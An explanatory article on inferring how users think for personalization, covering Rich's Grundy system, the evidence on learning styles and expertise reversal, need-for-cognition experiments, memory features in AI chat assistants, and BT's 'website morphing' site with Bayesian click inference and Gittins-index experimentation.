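# Inferring how a user thinks from early interactions, and the risks of doing so

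## What it means to profile how someone thinks

User profiling, or user modelling, means recording or inferring facts about a person so that a computer system can adapt to that person. The resulting record is the user's profile. Many profiles describe a person's tastes, such as which films they enjoy. Others describe how a person takes in information and likes to be helped. A system uses these to choose an interaction mode, which is the form its help takes, such as a short answer, a detailed answer, or a series of guiding questions.

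*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient with no medical training who both ask an AI assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols, while the patient wants to know in plain words what to do. The patient may not find a usable instruction in the therapist's answer, and the therapist would learn nothing new from the patient's. An answer pitched at the average user risks being too technical for one and too thin for the other. The assistant cannot tell the two apart from their identically worded questions, and neither is likely to mention their background unprompted. This is called a cold start, meaning that the system has to act with little or no data about the user.

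This invented example shows only that a single answer can fail to meet someone's needs. How often that happens, and how far the answer falls short, depend on how much real users differ and whether a system can detect the differences.

### Four steps, and an early system that took them

A system that adapts to how people think observes some behaviour, infers a trait from it, chooses an interaction mode to suit that trait, and updates the inference when the user reacts. For example, if a user's question about back pain contains the phrase "lumbar radiculopathy", the assistant may infer clinical training and write a technical answer. If the user then replies, "What does that mean?", the assistant should revise its inference.

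All four steps are easy to see in Grundy, a program that suggested novels. Its designer, the computer scientist Elaine Rich, built it around stereotypes, by which she meant bundles of characteristics that tend to occur together. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes a session in which a new user typed the name John Greene. The program inferred from "John" that the user was a man and applied its stereotype for men, which predicted a liking for suspense and fast plots and a dislike of romance. It then asked for a few words of self-description, which could trigger further stereotypes. The user's list included "humorous", "Jewish" and "eccentric". The program inferred liberal politics from "Jewish", and on that basis it suggested a novel about a young woman who trains as a nun and leaves just before her final vows. It had also inferred an interest in religion, so it mentioned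 the book's religious conflict as an attraction.

John did not like the sound of Grundy's suggestion. The program asked him about its reasons one by one, starting with the least certain, until he said that the relationship of man to God did not interest him. Grundy corrected that entry and continued from "eccentric", with more success.

It could do this because each entry in a profile had four parts: an attribute, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000, and the reasons for the entry. Where stereotypes disagreed about something measured on a scale, such as piety, Grundy took an average weighted by the ratings. Rich also noticed that early inferences counted for more than later ones because they affected which questions and books came next, although no rule gave them priority.

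Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They said they might like 102 of the 141 books chosen using a profile (72 per cent), compared with 54 of the 114 picked at random (47 per cent). The gap is large, but better choices may not explain all of it, because the profile also determined which features of a book Grundy mentioned. The random books came with randomly selected features. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A stronger one would have been the best single version, meaning the design that does best on average when everyone gets the same one. Here, that might be a short list of widely loved novels.

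Grundy's stereotypes predicted that ten of the users would care about the conflict between art and science, and nine did. The exception fitted three stereotypes, scientist, artist and contemplative, all of which predicted that this person would care. Three stereotypes that share an assumption provide less evidence than three independent ones.

### Five things the same behaviour can point to

Grundy dealt with tastes and personality. Inferring how somebody thinks is harder, because one piece of behaviour fits several quite different interpretations, as when a user answers a long explanation with "just tell me what to do".

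How a user approaches early interactions could reflect their cognitive style, a supposedly stable way of taking in and processing information. Psychologists often contrast an analytic style, which works through the parts, with a holistic one, which starts from the whole. If style explains the approach, the user should lean the same way in other subjects and a year later.

A user's behavior in early interactions could reflect ability, such as when the user finds a long chain of reasoning hard to follow. Ability is how well someone does something, so more of it is better, whereas style is meant to describe how someone works, with no better or worse end. Confusing the two can be insulting as well as wrong, since a system that treats "holistic" as "less able" will start leaving out the difficult parts.

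Prior knowledge is what the person already knows about the subject at hand. It is the main difference between the therapist and the patient, who might be equally clever and analytic. It often doesn't carry over to other subjects, so the therapist who asks about tax law ten minutes later may be a complete beginner.

The user may just be in a hurry, in pain, or frightened. These states pass, so they are very little evidence of what the same person will want tomorrow.

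Or the user likes numbered steps and dislikes paragraphs. That is a preference for a format, and it needs no deeper explanation.

Three of these can change within a day. A passing state can change in minutes, and prior knowledge can change during a single conversation as the user learns from it. Format preferences shift with the task. Bose and colleagues describe someone who wants rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology. Cognitive style and ability should, by definition, hold steady over a day, although tiredness or distress can hide an ability for a few hours.

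The label a system gives a guess about a user determines how long the guess lasts. If someone running for a train sends a terse message, an assistant that labels it "hurried" will be wrong for an hour at most, but one that labels it "prefers brief answers" may give that person answers that are too short for months. Rich separated short-term from long-term knowledge about users for a related reason. She expected the two to need different techniques, and saw that a system using short-term facts has to detect when they stop being true.

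### Explicit and implicit signals

Evidence for these traits can be explicit or implicit. Explicit signals are what users deliberately tell the system by answering a question, changing a setting or giving an instruction. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of what a person might ask its assistant, Gemini, to remember: always give vegetarian recipes, the user does not own a car, the user is an English teacher. Implicit signals are by-products of doing something else, such as which links people click, what words they choose and how long they pause before replying. In 1979, Rich was already suggesting that fast typing pointed to a secretary, a computer scientist or a reporter, and that a newcomer who immediately used an advanced command was probably an expert.

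Even an explicit signal often leaves much to infer. A user who says "I'm an English teacher" has stated their job, but not whether they want grammatical terms in an explanation of Spanish verbs. When John told Grundy that he was Jewish, the program inferred that he was interested in theology. A direct instruction about format, such as "answer in three sentences", leaves far less room for this kind of mistake because the user specifies the interaction mode, so the system doesn't have to infer it from a trait.

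Rich nevertheless preferred to have the system build the profile, because she thought people describe themselves inaccurately and find it annoying to do so. She accepted that a system working from behaviour has to cope with wrong and contradictory inferences, a problem that explicit statements largely avoid.

Implicit signals are rarely conclusive, so a careful system uses each one to adjust the probability of a hypothesis about the user. The adjusted figure, called the posterior probability, is the starting probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the competing hypotheses add up to one. If one in ten people who ask about back pain is a clinician, and clinicians are nine times as likely as everyone else to write "lumbar", then the word raises the probability that the user is a clinician from 10 to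 50 per cent.

A probability of one half is far from certain, but the system still has to answer. The factor of nine also needs checking against real users. Many patients copy such words from a doctor's letter, and the more who do, the weaker the evidence the words provide. Grundy's confidence ratings served a similar purpose with rougher arithmetic, while Bose and colleagues apply the probability rule itself each time a new user answers one of their system's questions.

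### From Grundy to assistants with memory

The *Preface* to a 1988 volume on user modelling gives two possible starting dates for the field: 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began to publish on dialogue systems that took account of a speaker's intentions, and 1979, when Rich reported on Grundy. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) argued that designers usually build for one typical user and that people often vary too much for this to work. By 1988 there were enough systems to need a survey, and Kass and Finin, in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, set out the types of information that a program might have to keep about its user. Chat assistants have since brought user modelling to the general public. OpenAI announced in its forum on 10 April 2025 that ChatGPT could use all of a person's past conversations (*ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations*, 2025). Anthropic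 gave all Claude users persistent memory in March 2026, according to Glennon in *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*. Google followed in November 2026 with a page where Gemini users can read and edit what it has stored, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*.

"Memory" is a slightly misleading word for what these products do, because the underlying model almost never changes in response to a user's messages. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that the application saves notes and gives the relevant ones to the model along with later messages. A person could therefore, in principle, read and correct the profile, but a bad note can do harm for as long as it stays on file. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system concludes that the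 user no longer has the allergy, and the error affects its later recommendations.

The companies draw their notes from different sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, though the sources vary by plan and region. Google can draw on more of a user's life outside the chatbot than the other companies can. Users can connect Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube, Maps, Search and Wallet, among other services, and Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* warns that the data may relate to race, religion or health. Google calls this kind of personalization Personal Intelligence, and its *Gemini Drops* says the feature is free for Gemini app users in the United States.

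Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, including the user's role, "communication preferences and working style". Of the three companies' descriptions, that phrase comes closest to a profile of how someone thinks. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. So by default, Claude could save the therapist's profession and the patient's preference for plain language, but not the patient's back problem.

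All three assistants show users a version of the profile. Claude lists its topics one by one. Gemini's Memory summary, in Keverenge's account, sorts details under headings such as background, relationships, work and interests, and keeps a history of changes. Google says the summary is only for adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad. ChatGPT also has a summary, and ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, much as Grundy kept its reasons. OpenAI cautions that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a response. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes anything like Grundy's confidence rating, so a user who reads "prefers concise answers" can't tell whether that is a firm conclusion or a guess.

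Users can also ask for an unpersonalized baseline, the response they would get if the system used no profile of them. In ChatGPT, they open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before it begins. In Claude, they turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. Gemini has been more flexible. A help page from March 2026 describes a switch that works partway through a chat, although the model can still draw on earlier parts of that chat. The page also describes a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a reply, which gives users a simple way to see what the profile changed.

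An assistant with a long memory of a user still faces cold starts. Bose and colleagues point out that they recur whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier conversations did not cover. A year of programming questions gives an assistant little evidence of how someone wants a diagnosis explained.

Deleting a stored fact takes more work than reading it, because copies can be stored in several places. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned the fact, then to remove it from any file or connected app. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" only makes the subject come up less. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the memory entries that came from it, so users have to remove those separately. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes a test in which the journalist Megan Ellis told Gemini to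 remove the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats.

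## Which traits are worth inferring

Even if a system could read a user's cognitive style perfectly from the first message, it might have no use for the information. A trait is worth inferring only if people who differ on it do best with different interaction modes. Suppose a designer builds two versions of an assistant, one with detailed answers and one with short ones, assigns users to them at random, and then sets everyone the same comprehension test. These are the average scores, all invented:

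| | Detailed answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic users | 80 | 74 |
| Holistic users | 70 | 66 |

The trait predicts scores quite well, since analytic users score 10 points higher than holistic users with detailed answers and 8 points higher with short ones. Detail also helps analytic users slightly more than holistic users (6 points against 4). But both groups do better with detail, so the system should give everyone detailed answers, whatever their style. If holistic users scored 76 with short answers instead of 66, their style would matter, because they would do better with short answers while analytic users would still do better with detailed ones. Statisticians call this pattern a crossover interaction.

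A crossover is still not enough if the system often guesses wrong. Suppose holistic users score 76 with short answers, and eight in ten users are analytic. Giving everyone detail produces an average of 78. Perfect knowledge of each user's style would raise that to 79.2. A system that classifies three-quarters of each group correctly, and acts on every guess, would average 77.7, which is worse than not personalizing. With these numbers, the system has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to do better than giving everyone detail, or else act only when it is fairly sure.

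### The standard of proof for learning styles

Education researchers have argued for decades about learning styles, the view that people differ in which mode of instruction works best for them. The most common version, the matching hypothesis, is that people learn best when the teaching matches their preferred style, so a "visual learner" should get pictures. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out what an experiment must do to support this hypothesis. Researchers must sort learners into at least two groups by style, randomly assign the people in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The method with the best average score in one group must then differ from the method with the best average score in the other.

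They also warned that crossing lines on a graph can be misread. If analytic users scored 80 with detail and 60 without, and holistic users scored 70 and 66, a graph with the two versions along the bottom would show two lines crossing, even though detail was better for both groups. To show that the groups do better with different versions, the lines have to cross when the styles are along the bottom.

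Pashler and colleagues found one study, among several thousand articles on learning styles, that might meet the standard. Robert Sternberg and three co-authors had tested 324 gifted high-school students for analytical, creative and practical ability, then taught them psychology in classes that emphasized one of these abilities or, as a control, memory. Students whose class matched their strength did better on two of the three kinds of assessment. However, the result came from only the 112 students with one clear strength, and the researchers dropped outliers without saying why and did not report the raw scores for each condition. Pashler and colleagues considered the evidence tenuous.

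Better-designed studies mostly pointed the other way. Laura Massa and Richard Mayer ran three experiments with a computer lesson on electronics, in which the help screens offered either extra text or diagrams. They tried nearly 20 ways of sorting visual from verbal learners, and none produced the crossover. Their questionnaires did predict which kind of help students would choose. A system that tracks clicks could therefore correctly infer that someone favours diagrams and show them more, without helping them learn more.

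Pashler and colleagues found "virtually no evidence" for the required pattern. They accepted one exception to their test. If a method helps one group and makes no difference to another, sorting people may be worthwhile even without a crossover, for instance because the method is expensive. The same reasoning applies to an assistant's answers. If holistic users need ten extra minutes of reading to gain their 4 points, some would sensibly choose the short answer.

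### A positive average with few crossovers

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) advise against matching instruction to learning styles, but their paper *Is it really a neuromyth?* provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of it. The paper combined 21 studies, with 1,712 participants in total, that compared matched with unmatched instruction for styles such as visual, auditory and verbal. Matching had a small but statistically reliable benefit, improving learning by 0.32 standard deviations (the abstract gives 0.31), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57.

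An average like this can be positive even when the same version is best for everyone. In the first table, if detailed answers count as the match for analytic users and short answers as the match for holistic users, matching raises the analytic users' results by 6 points and lowers the holistic users' by 4. With equal numbers in each group, the average benefit of matching is 1 point, even though both groups do better with detailed answers. A designer needs to know whether matching beats the best single version, but this average only compares matched teaching with mismatched teaching.

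So the number of crossovers matters more. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found them in 11 of 42 learning measures, or 26 per cent. They counted a crossover whenever matching produced better results for at least two styles, by any margin. If matching had no effect and chance decided which condition scored higher, a quarter of measures with two styles and half of those with three would count as crossovers. The rate would be lower where one format is better for everybody. The 26 per cent is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond chance.

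Only five of the 21 studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, and most of the studies with a crossover did not. Studies usually fell short because the researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were. Better and worse studies did not differ significantly in their results, so poor quality may not explain the positive average. But every study lasted a single session, and 85 per cent excluded some participants from the analysis because their style scores were too unclear to classify, which an assistant cannot do with its users.

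The results also varied widely. If the effects follow a bell curve with the between-study variation that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger estimated, matching would do harm in roughly a third of studies like these. They could not find what distinguished the studies where matching worked from those where it failed.

Expectation may explain some of the benefit. They describe an experiment by Moser and Zumbach in which students took a learning-styles test and were then given a false result. The students learned more from material that matched the false label, but matching material to their real style didn't help. Most of the 21 studies asked people about their style shortly before the lesson, so expectation could have affected those results too.

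Changes that give every student the same version of a lesson work as well as matching or better, and they don't require a questionnaire. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger cite a gain of 0.70 standard deviations from having students listen to an explanation while looking at pictures, instead of reading it next to the pictures. Breaking a lesson into segments that learners take at their own pace produces a gain of 0.32, the same as matching.

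Another review, summarized in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), drew on 17 meta-analyses and found that matching instruction to learning style had an effect of just 0.04. Studies that only correlated style with achievement found an average of 0.24, but the reviewers thought many of them had confused learning styles with learning strategies. Even a sound correlation, like the 10-point gap between analytic and holistic users, would help predict who will score higher without showing what to give them.

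### What defenders of cognitive styles reply

Some people think in unusual ways. *Einstein's Beams and Feynman's Colors* (2025) gives examples from mathematics: Manjul Bhargava turns to his tabla drums when he is stuck, Maryam Mirzakhani sketched on giant sheets of paper on the floor, and Martin Hairer hears music in equations. The essay argues that these ways of thinking are more than preferences.

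That may well be true, and Pashler and colleagues agree that people differ in their aptitudes as well as their preferences. But these mathematicians found their own methods, and nobody knows how they would have done with each other's. The examples support giving people several tools and letting them choose, but they don't show that an outsider could have chosen for the mathematicians, especially from a few early interactions.

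Another reply is that styles are less fixed than their critics assume. A 2014 review by Maria Kozhevnikov, Carol Evans and Stephen Kosslyn treats cognitive style as "environmentally sensitive individual differences in cognition". If style depends on a person's surroundings, the failure to find one best method for each type of learner is less surprising. Storing the style in a profile is also harder to justify, since a label inferred at work might be wrong at home.

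Defenders of learning styles can fairly say, too, that the evidence is narrow. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger covered only the format of instruction, such as words or pictures, whereas an assistant may have to choose between giving a short answer and asking a series of guiding questions. Pashler and colleagues wrote that many styles have "simply not been tested at all", so one of them might yet pass a test. Until someone tests a style, though, a designer who uses it is guessing, and the guess can do harm. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews research on teaching, warns that labelling pupils as particular kinds of learner is likely to undermine their belief that they can succeed through effort.

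### Prior knowledge and the expertise reversal effect

The evidence for inferring prior knowledge is much stronger. Help that is good for novices can become useless or harmful as they learn, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains this pattern by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about and can handle very little new information at once. Experts have organized knowledge in long-term memory that lets them treat many details as a single unit. Novices lack this knowledge, so they need step-by-step guidance in its place. An expert given the same guidance has to read it and reconcile it with what they already know, which takes up working memory they could have used for the problem.

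One series of experiments followed trainees as they learned to work with electrical wiring diagrams. At first, they scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a fault-finding test when the diagrams had explanations written into them. After intensive training, they scored 0.88 standard deviations higher with the diagrams alone. Vocabulary showed a similar pattern. Fifth-grade pupils understood a text better when definitions appeared directly above the difficult words, while university students did better with a separate glossary at the end.

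In another experiment Kalyuga reviews, high-school students learned coordinate geometry either from worked examples, which set out a full solution, or by solving problems themselves. Worked examples helped the less knowledgeable students by 1.20 standard deviations and set the more knowledgeable ones back by 0.36. The better method therefore depended on how much the student already knew, and wrongly leaving out guidance would do much more harm than wrongly including it. Taking these figures at face value, a system should include guidance unless it is more than 77 per cent sure that the user is one of the more knowledgeable. In the back-pain example, the word "lumbar" raised the probability that the user was a clinician to only 50 per cent, so if the stakes there were similar, the assistant should still explain its terms.

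The harm to experts is less certain than the benefit to novices. Many of the expert groups had fewer than 30 people, and in some studies the experts did about equally well either way. The difficulty of the material also matters. In a simulation of how gases behave, pictures of burners and weights helped beginners and hindered more knowledgeable pupils when the task involved only two quantities, but helped both groups when it involved three. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes research on expertise reversal as contradictory and mentions a study in which worked examples were especially useful to students who already knew more. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) suggests that worked examples may fail to help knowledgeable students when the problems are structured. Even where guidance does experts no harm, leaving it out saves them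 time, which is the exception Pashler and colleagues allowed.

Expertise in Kalyuga's sense is very narrow, so a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Experts typically skip the intermediate steps and move quickly to an advanced stage of the solution. An assistant can look for this with a single question about what the user would do first, without needing a theory of how the user thinks.

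### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys hard thinking and is willing to do it when nobody requires it. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire and treat it as a stable trait. It is distinct from ability, so somebody with a low score may reason well but still accept a computer's recommendation without checking it.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried adapting help to this trait. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. A simulated AI, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, could offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button that revealed both, or nothing.

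First, 142 people worked through the task with randomly varied help. An algorithm then estimated which kind of help worked best in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the person's need for cognition (high or low), the type of problem, whether the AI was right, and two measures of what the person knew. The algorithm scored each choice of help by the reward

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answered a similar question correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards accuracy now, and setting it to 1 rewards learning.

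The best help for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition, but the best help for learning did. The algorithm more often gave people with low need for cognition an explanation alone or a button, both of which leave some of the thinking to the user.

The researchers then tried these policies on new people. In the first experiment, with 316 participants, those with low need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, while those with high need for cognition learned about as much under either. In the second, with 964 participants, the learning policy's advantage disappeared. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that cutting the number of questions with help from 21 to 15 had left participants too little practice.

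The accuracy policies did better, and in both experiments and both groups they outperformed always showing everyone a recommendation and explanation. The trait contributed little to this success, which came largely from withholding help when the AI was wrong. That was possible only because the researchers had supplied information about when the AI was wrong, whereas a real assistant has at best an estimate of its own uncertainty.

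The experiments also never gave either group the policy meant for the other, so they cannot show that people with low need for cognition require a different policy from everyone else.

The study found one useful difference in behaviour. When help was behind a button, people with high need for cognition opened it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those with low need for cognition. If an assistant makes its explanations optional, the people least inclined to think hard about an answer will mostly miss them. In the second experiment, showing an explanation without a recommendation helped people with low need for cognition learn more than showing both did, but it also led them to follow the AI's mistakes more often.

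### Recent experiments with generative AI

Generative AI makes it easy to produce several versions of an explanation, which removes an old objection to matching, but matching still needs a crossover to justify it. In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers*, Noviello, Sibia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned beginners to AI-generated narrated animations, lightly edited by a researcher, or to written explanations of the same code. The animations improved performance on exercises immediately afterwards among 151 students at Delft University of Technology, but made no significant difference overall among 961 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Exam results did not differ between the groups at either university.

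Noviello and colleagues also report that the effect of the animations depended on a student's engagement profile, and they see this as a reason to personalize. But they grouped students using a survey from the end of the course, after everyone had used the materials. To guide its first choice for a new student, a system would need the profile before the lesson, when those answers don't exist yet. The materials could also have changed students' answers, since the Toronto students who watched animations reported more "constructive" engagement than those who read text.

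*It's Not How They Talk, It's Who They Are* (Xuan, Salminen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 students in a ten-week course who had never used AI before. Their learning style predicted what they asked an educational chatbot. For example, students in the "verbal" group leaned towards critical analysis, and those in the "social" group wanted guidance about assessments. The way students interacted with the chatbot had no significant effect on engagement. This is some evidence that style labels reflect real differences in behaviour, but it does not show that students would learn more from answers tailored to their learning style.

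*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) found that knowledge mattered when people used a language model to find new ways of framing a design problem. Participants who had done well on a quiz felt more in control than novices did, and their frames scored about 13 per cent higher for novelty. A designer would still have to find out whether a different kind of help would let novices catch up.

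### A lasting trait or the present task

A system can sensibly start with the task by estimating, before each answer, what the user already knows about the subject, how much time they have, and whether they want a result or want to learn. The user's goal can change which kind of help is best, even for the same person. Within each group, Buçinca and colleagues' algorithm chose different help for accuracy than for learning. The system should discard these estimates when the task ends.

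A system should infer a lasting trait only if the trait would improve on those estimates. That requires an experiment, using the modes the system offers, that shows either a crossover or a benefit to one group large enough to justify sorting people. The trait must hold across subjects, and the system must reach the same conclusion when it meets the same person again. Its guesses must also be accurate enough that acting on them works better than giving everyone the best single version. These requirements are hard to meet with a few clicks, since even questionnaires can be unreliable, as the style scales were in a website experiment with the telecoms company BT.

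By this rule, an assistant should make a new estimate of a user's prior knowledge for each subject and leave analytic and holistic labels out of the profile. Where the aim is to teach, need for cognition is worth testing in an experiment, provided that some people receive the help designed for the other group. If a user asks for diagrams, the system can record the request without deciding that they are a visual learner.

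## Inferring a thinking style from the first clicks

The BT experiment tried to replace the style questionnaire with a visitor's clicks. *Website Morphing* (Hauser, Urban and colleagues, 2009) describes a site for selling broadband that estimates a visitor's cognitive style from about ten clicks, then changes its layout to suit. The paper is unusually useful to designers because it reports how the site would do if everyone saw the same version, a comparison that most work on personalization leaves out.

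### Sixteen kinds of visitor and eight versions of a site

To infer thinking style from clicks, a system first needs data on the clicks of people whose style is known. Hauser and colleagues paid 835 current and potential broadband customers in Britain £15 each to complete a long survey. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of eight versions of an experimental BT site to explore, and then said how likely they were to buy. They also chose between pairs of web pages and answered 13 questions about how they think.

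The researchers expected the answers to produce two separate scales, analytic or holistic and visual or verbal, but these merged into one, leaving four dimensions in total. Three had a reported reliability, a measure of a scale's consistency that runs from 0 to 1: leader or follower (0.80), analytic and visual or holistic and verbal (0.56), and impulsive or deliberative (0.55). The fourth, reader or listener, was measured with a single question. Splitting each of the four dimensions at the median gave 16 segments.

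Hauser and colleagues admit that some of these reliabilities are lower than they would like. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who took two equivalent questionnaires with a reliability of 0.55 would land on the same side of the median about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The chance of landing on the same side of all three multi-question scales is about 38 per cent. So the segments that the site was supposed to infer from clicks were themselves unreliable.

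The impulsive scale may also have measured something other than style. It used a question in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People who priced the ball at ten cents were classed as impulsive, and everyone else as deliberative. The correct answer is five cents, so the question is at least partly a test of ability.

The eight versions of the site came from three either-or choices: graphs or words, a little information or a lot, and a few recommended plans or all of them. In one version, a technology-magazine editor compared plans on ten characteristics and showed a bar chart of prices. In another, visitors could listen to a typical user, who compared plans on only four.

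### What one click is worth

*Morph the Web to Build Empathy, Trust and Sales* (Urban, Hauser and colleagues, 2009) explains the idea to managers. The home page offered four areas. A visitor who went first to the plan comparison was probably analytic, since they could expect a lot of data there, and one who went first to the adviser was more likely to be holistic. Choosing the learning centre suggested that a visitor was deliberative and analytic, and choosing the community pages suggested that they were deliberative and holistic.

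The site did not rely on these intuitions. Hauser and colleagues described every link by ten features, such as whether it led to graphs or to a post by another customer, and used the survey to estimate how much each segment liked each feature. Adding up the weights for a link's features gives its score, s. The model then predicts the probability that a visitor in segment r will click on link j:

P(j | r) = exp(s_rj) / Σ_k exp(s_rk)

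The sum runs over all the available links, so the probabilities add up to one. This is a logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. It accounts for the alternatives, which matters because choosing a chart over a page of text is stronger evidence of a visitor's style than choosing one chart over another.

After each click, the site updates the probability of every segment by the rule described earlier for the word "lumbar", starting from the segment's share of the survey (the sign ∝ stands for the final rescaling):

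P(r | clicks) ∝ P(r) × P(click 1 | r) × P(click 2 | r) × … × P(click n | r)

Suppose analytic visitors pick a comparison tool 60 per cent of the time and everyone else picks it 40 per cent. Each pick multiplies the odds that the visitor is analytic by 60/40, or 1.5. If the odds start even, one pick raises the probability to 60 per cent, two to 69 per cent and three to 77 per cent.

The actual BT site provided weaker evidence. The link to the plan comparison had an average weight of 2.56, with 0.67 added for analytic visitors and subtracted for holistic ones. If the four areas were otherwise alike, the model would predict that 74 per cent of analytic visitors and 53 per cent of holistic visitors went there first. Nearly everybody wants to compare prices, so a first click on the comparison raises the probability that a visitor is analytic from 50 per cent to only 58 per cent.

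Most of the other differences between styles were too small to detect. Only five of the model's 40 style-dependent weights had 90 per cent intervals that excluded zero. Four of these concerned the analytic–holistic dimension, and one concerned readers and listeners. The survey found no clear difference in clicks between leaders and followers, or between impulsive and deliberative people. So although the site had 16 segments, the clicks mainly distinguished analytic visitors from holistic ones.

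### Clicks that are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the clicks are independent once the visitor's style is known. For example, if a visitor is known to be analytic, the first click must not help predict the second. Hauser and colleagues made this assumption, but it can easily be false.

A visitor who opens a comparison tool will probably click inside it again, to see a second plan and then a third. If those later clicks follow more or less automatically from the first, the three together should count as one, and the probability should stay at 60 per cent instead of rising to 77. After ten such clicks, the formula would give 98 per cent. The error grows because each extra click raises the estimate without adding much information.

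Clicks can also share a cause other than thinking style. Someone whose contract runs out tonight may compare prices throughout this visit but not next week. The model also assigned identical tastes to everyone in a segment, although some holistic thinkers like tables. One who does will keep choosing them, and the site will count each choice as new evidence that the person is analytic.

To check for this problem, Gelman (2009) suggested in *Discussion of the Article “Website Morphing”* using the fitted model to simulate visitors' clicks and comparing the patterns with those of real users. If real users stay with one tool for much longer than simulated ones, the model is overconfident. Hauser, Urban and colleagues (2009) agreed in *Response to Comments on “Website Morphing”* that the check would be valuable, though it would take a lot of computing with their data. A designer who finds long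 runs can count each run as a single choice, or fit a model in which each click depends on the one before.

### Learning which version sells to whom

After the system identifies a visitor as analytic, it still has to determine what to show them. A designer may wrongly assume that analytic people want bar charts, so a second, outer loop learns from sales. With 16 segments and eight versions, it has 128 purchase probabilities to estimate.

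For each combination, the site counts sales, α, and visits without a sale, β, and estimates the chance of a sale as α / (α + β). Because a visitor's segment is never certain, the site divides the credit for a sale among the segments. If a visitor who is 70 per cent likely to be analytic buys after seeing a given version, the site adds 0.7 of a sale to the analytic count for that version and divides the other 0.3 among the remaining segments. A poor guess about style may therefore give the visitor the wrong version, and it also credits part of the sale to the wrong segment, which makes the segments look more alike than they are.

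The site also has to decide when to experiment. In their article for managers, Urban and colleagues imagine one version that reliably sells to 38 per cent of visitors and another that seems to sell to 37 per cent, though the company is less sure of that figure. Exploration means showing the second version, even though it currently looks worse, to learn whether it is better.

Some invented numbers show why this can be worthwhile. Suppose the second version's true sales rate is equally likely to be 30 or 44 per cent, and the site expects 10,000 more visitors. Showing it to the first 1,000 loses ten sales on average. But half the time the company will discover that the second version is 6 percentage points better and can show it to the other 9,000, for 540 extra sales. The average gain is therefore 270 sales, far more than the average loss of ten. With only a few visitors left, the experiment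 would not be worthwhile.

The statistician John Gittins found a way to put this reasoning into a single number for each option, now called the Gittins index. Imagine that the site could choose between an uncertain version and an imaginary one known to sell to a fixed share of visitors, G. The index is the value of G at which the two would be equally attractive. It credits the uncertain version with its expected sales now and also with what trying it would teach. Formally, the value of acting in the best way, V, is

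V(α, β) = max { G / (1 − a), [α / (α + β)] × [1 + a V(α + 1, β)] + [β / (α + β)] × a V(α, β + 1) }

The first term is the value of using the known version forever. The second is the value of trying the uncertain one once, updating the counts after a sale or a failure, and making the best choices from then on. The discount factor, a, is the value of a sale to the next visitor relative to a sale to this one. For a site with 100,000 visitors a year and a 10 per cent annual discount rate, a is about 0.999999, so future visitors count almost as much as the present one and the site explores a lot.

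Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible policy when the segment is known. In one simulated segment, all eight versions began with an index near 0.7, although the best of them sold to only 40 per cent of visitors, because the index included the value of learning. The site experimented until roughly the 1,200th visitor, switched briefly to the second-best version around the 2,500th after a run of lucky sales, and then returned to the best one. Over 5,000 visitors, it made 97 per cent of the sales it could have made if it had known the best version from the start.

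When the site is unsure of a visitor's segment, it averages each version's indices, weighted by the probability of each segment. Suppose version A has an index of 0.50 for analytic visitors and 0.30 for holistic ones, while version B has 0.42 for both. The site will choose A only if the visitor is more than 60 per cent likely to be analytic, and otherwise it will choose B, the safer version. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, although earlier work found it to be close.

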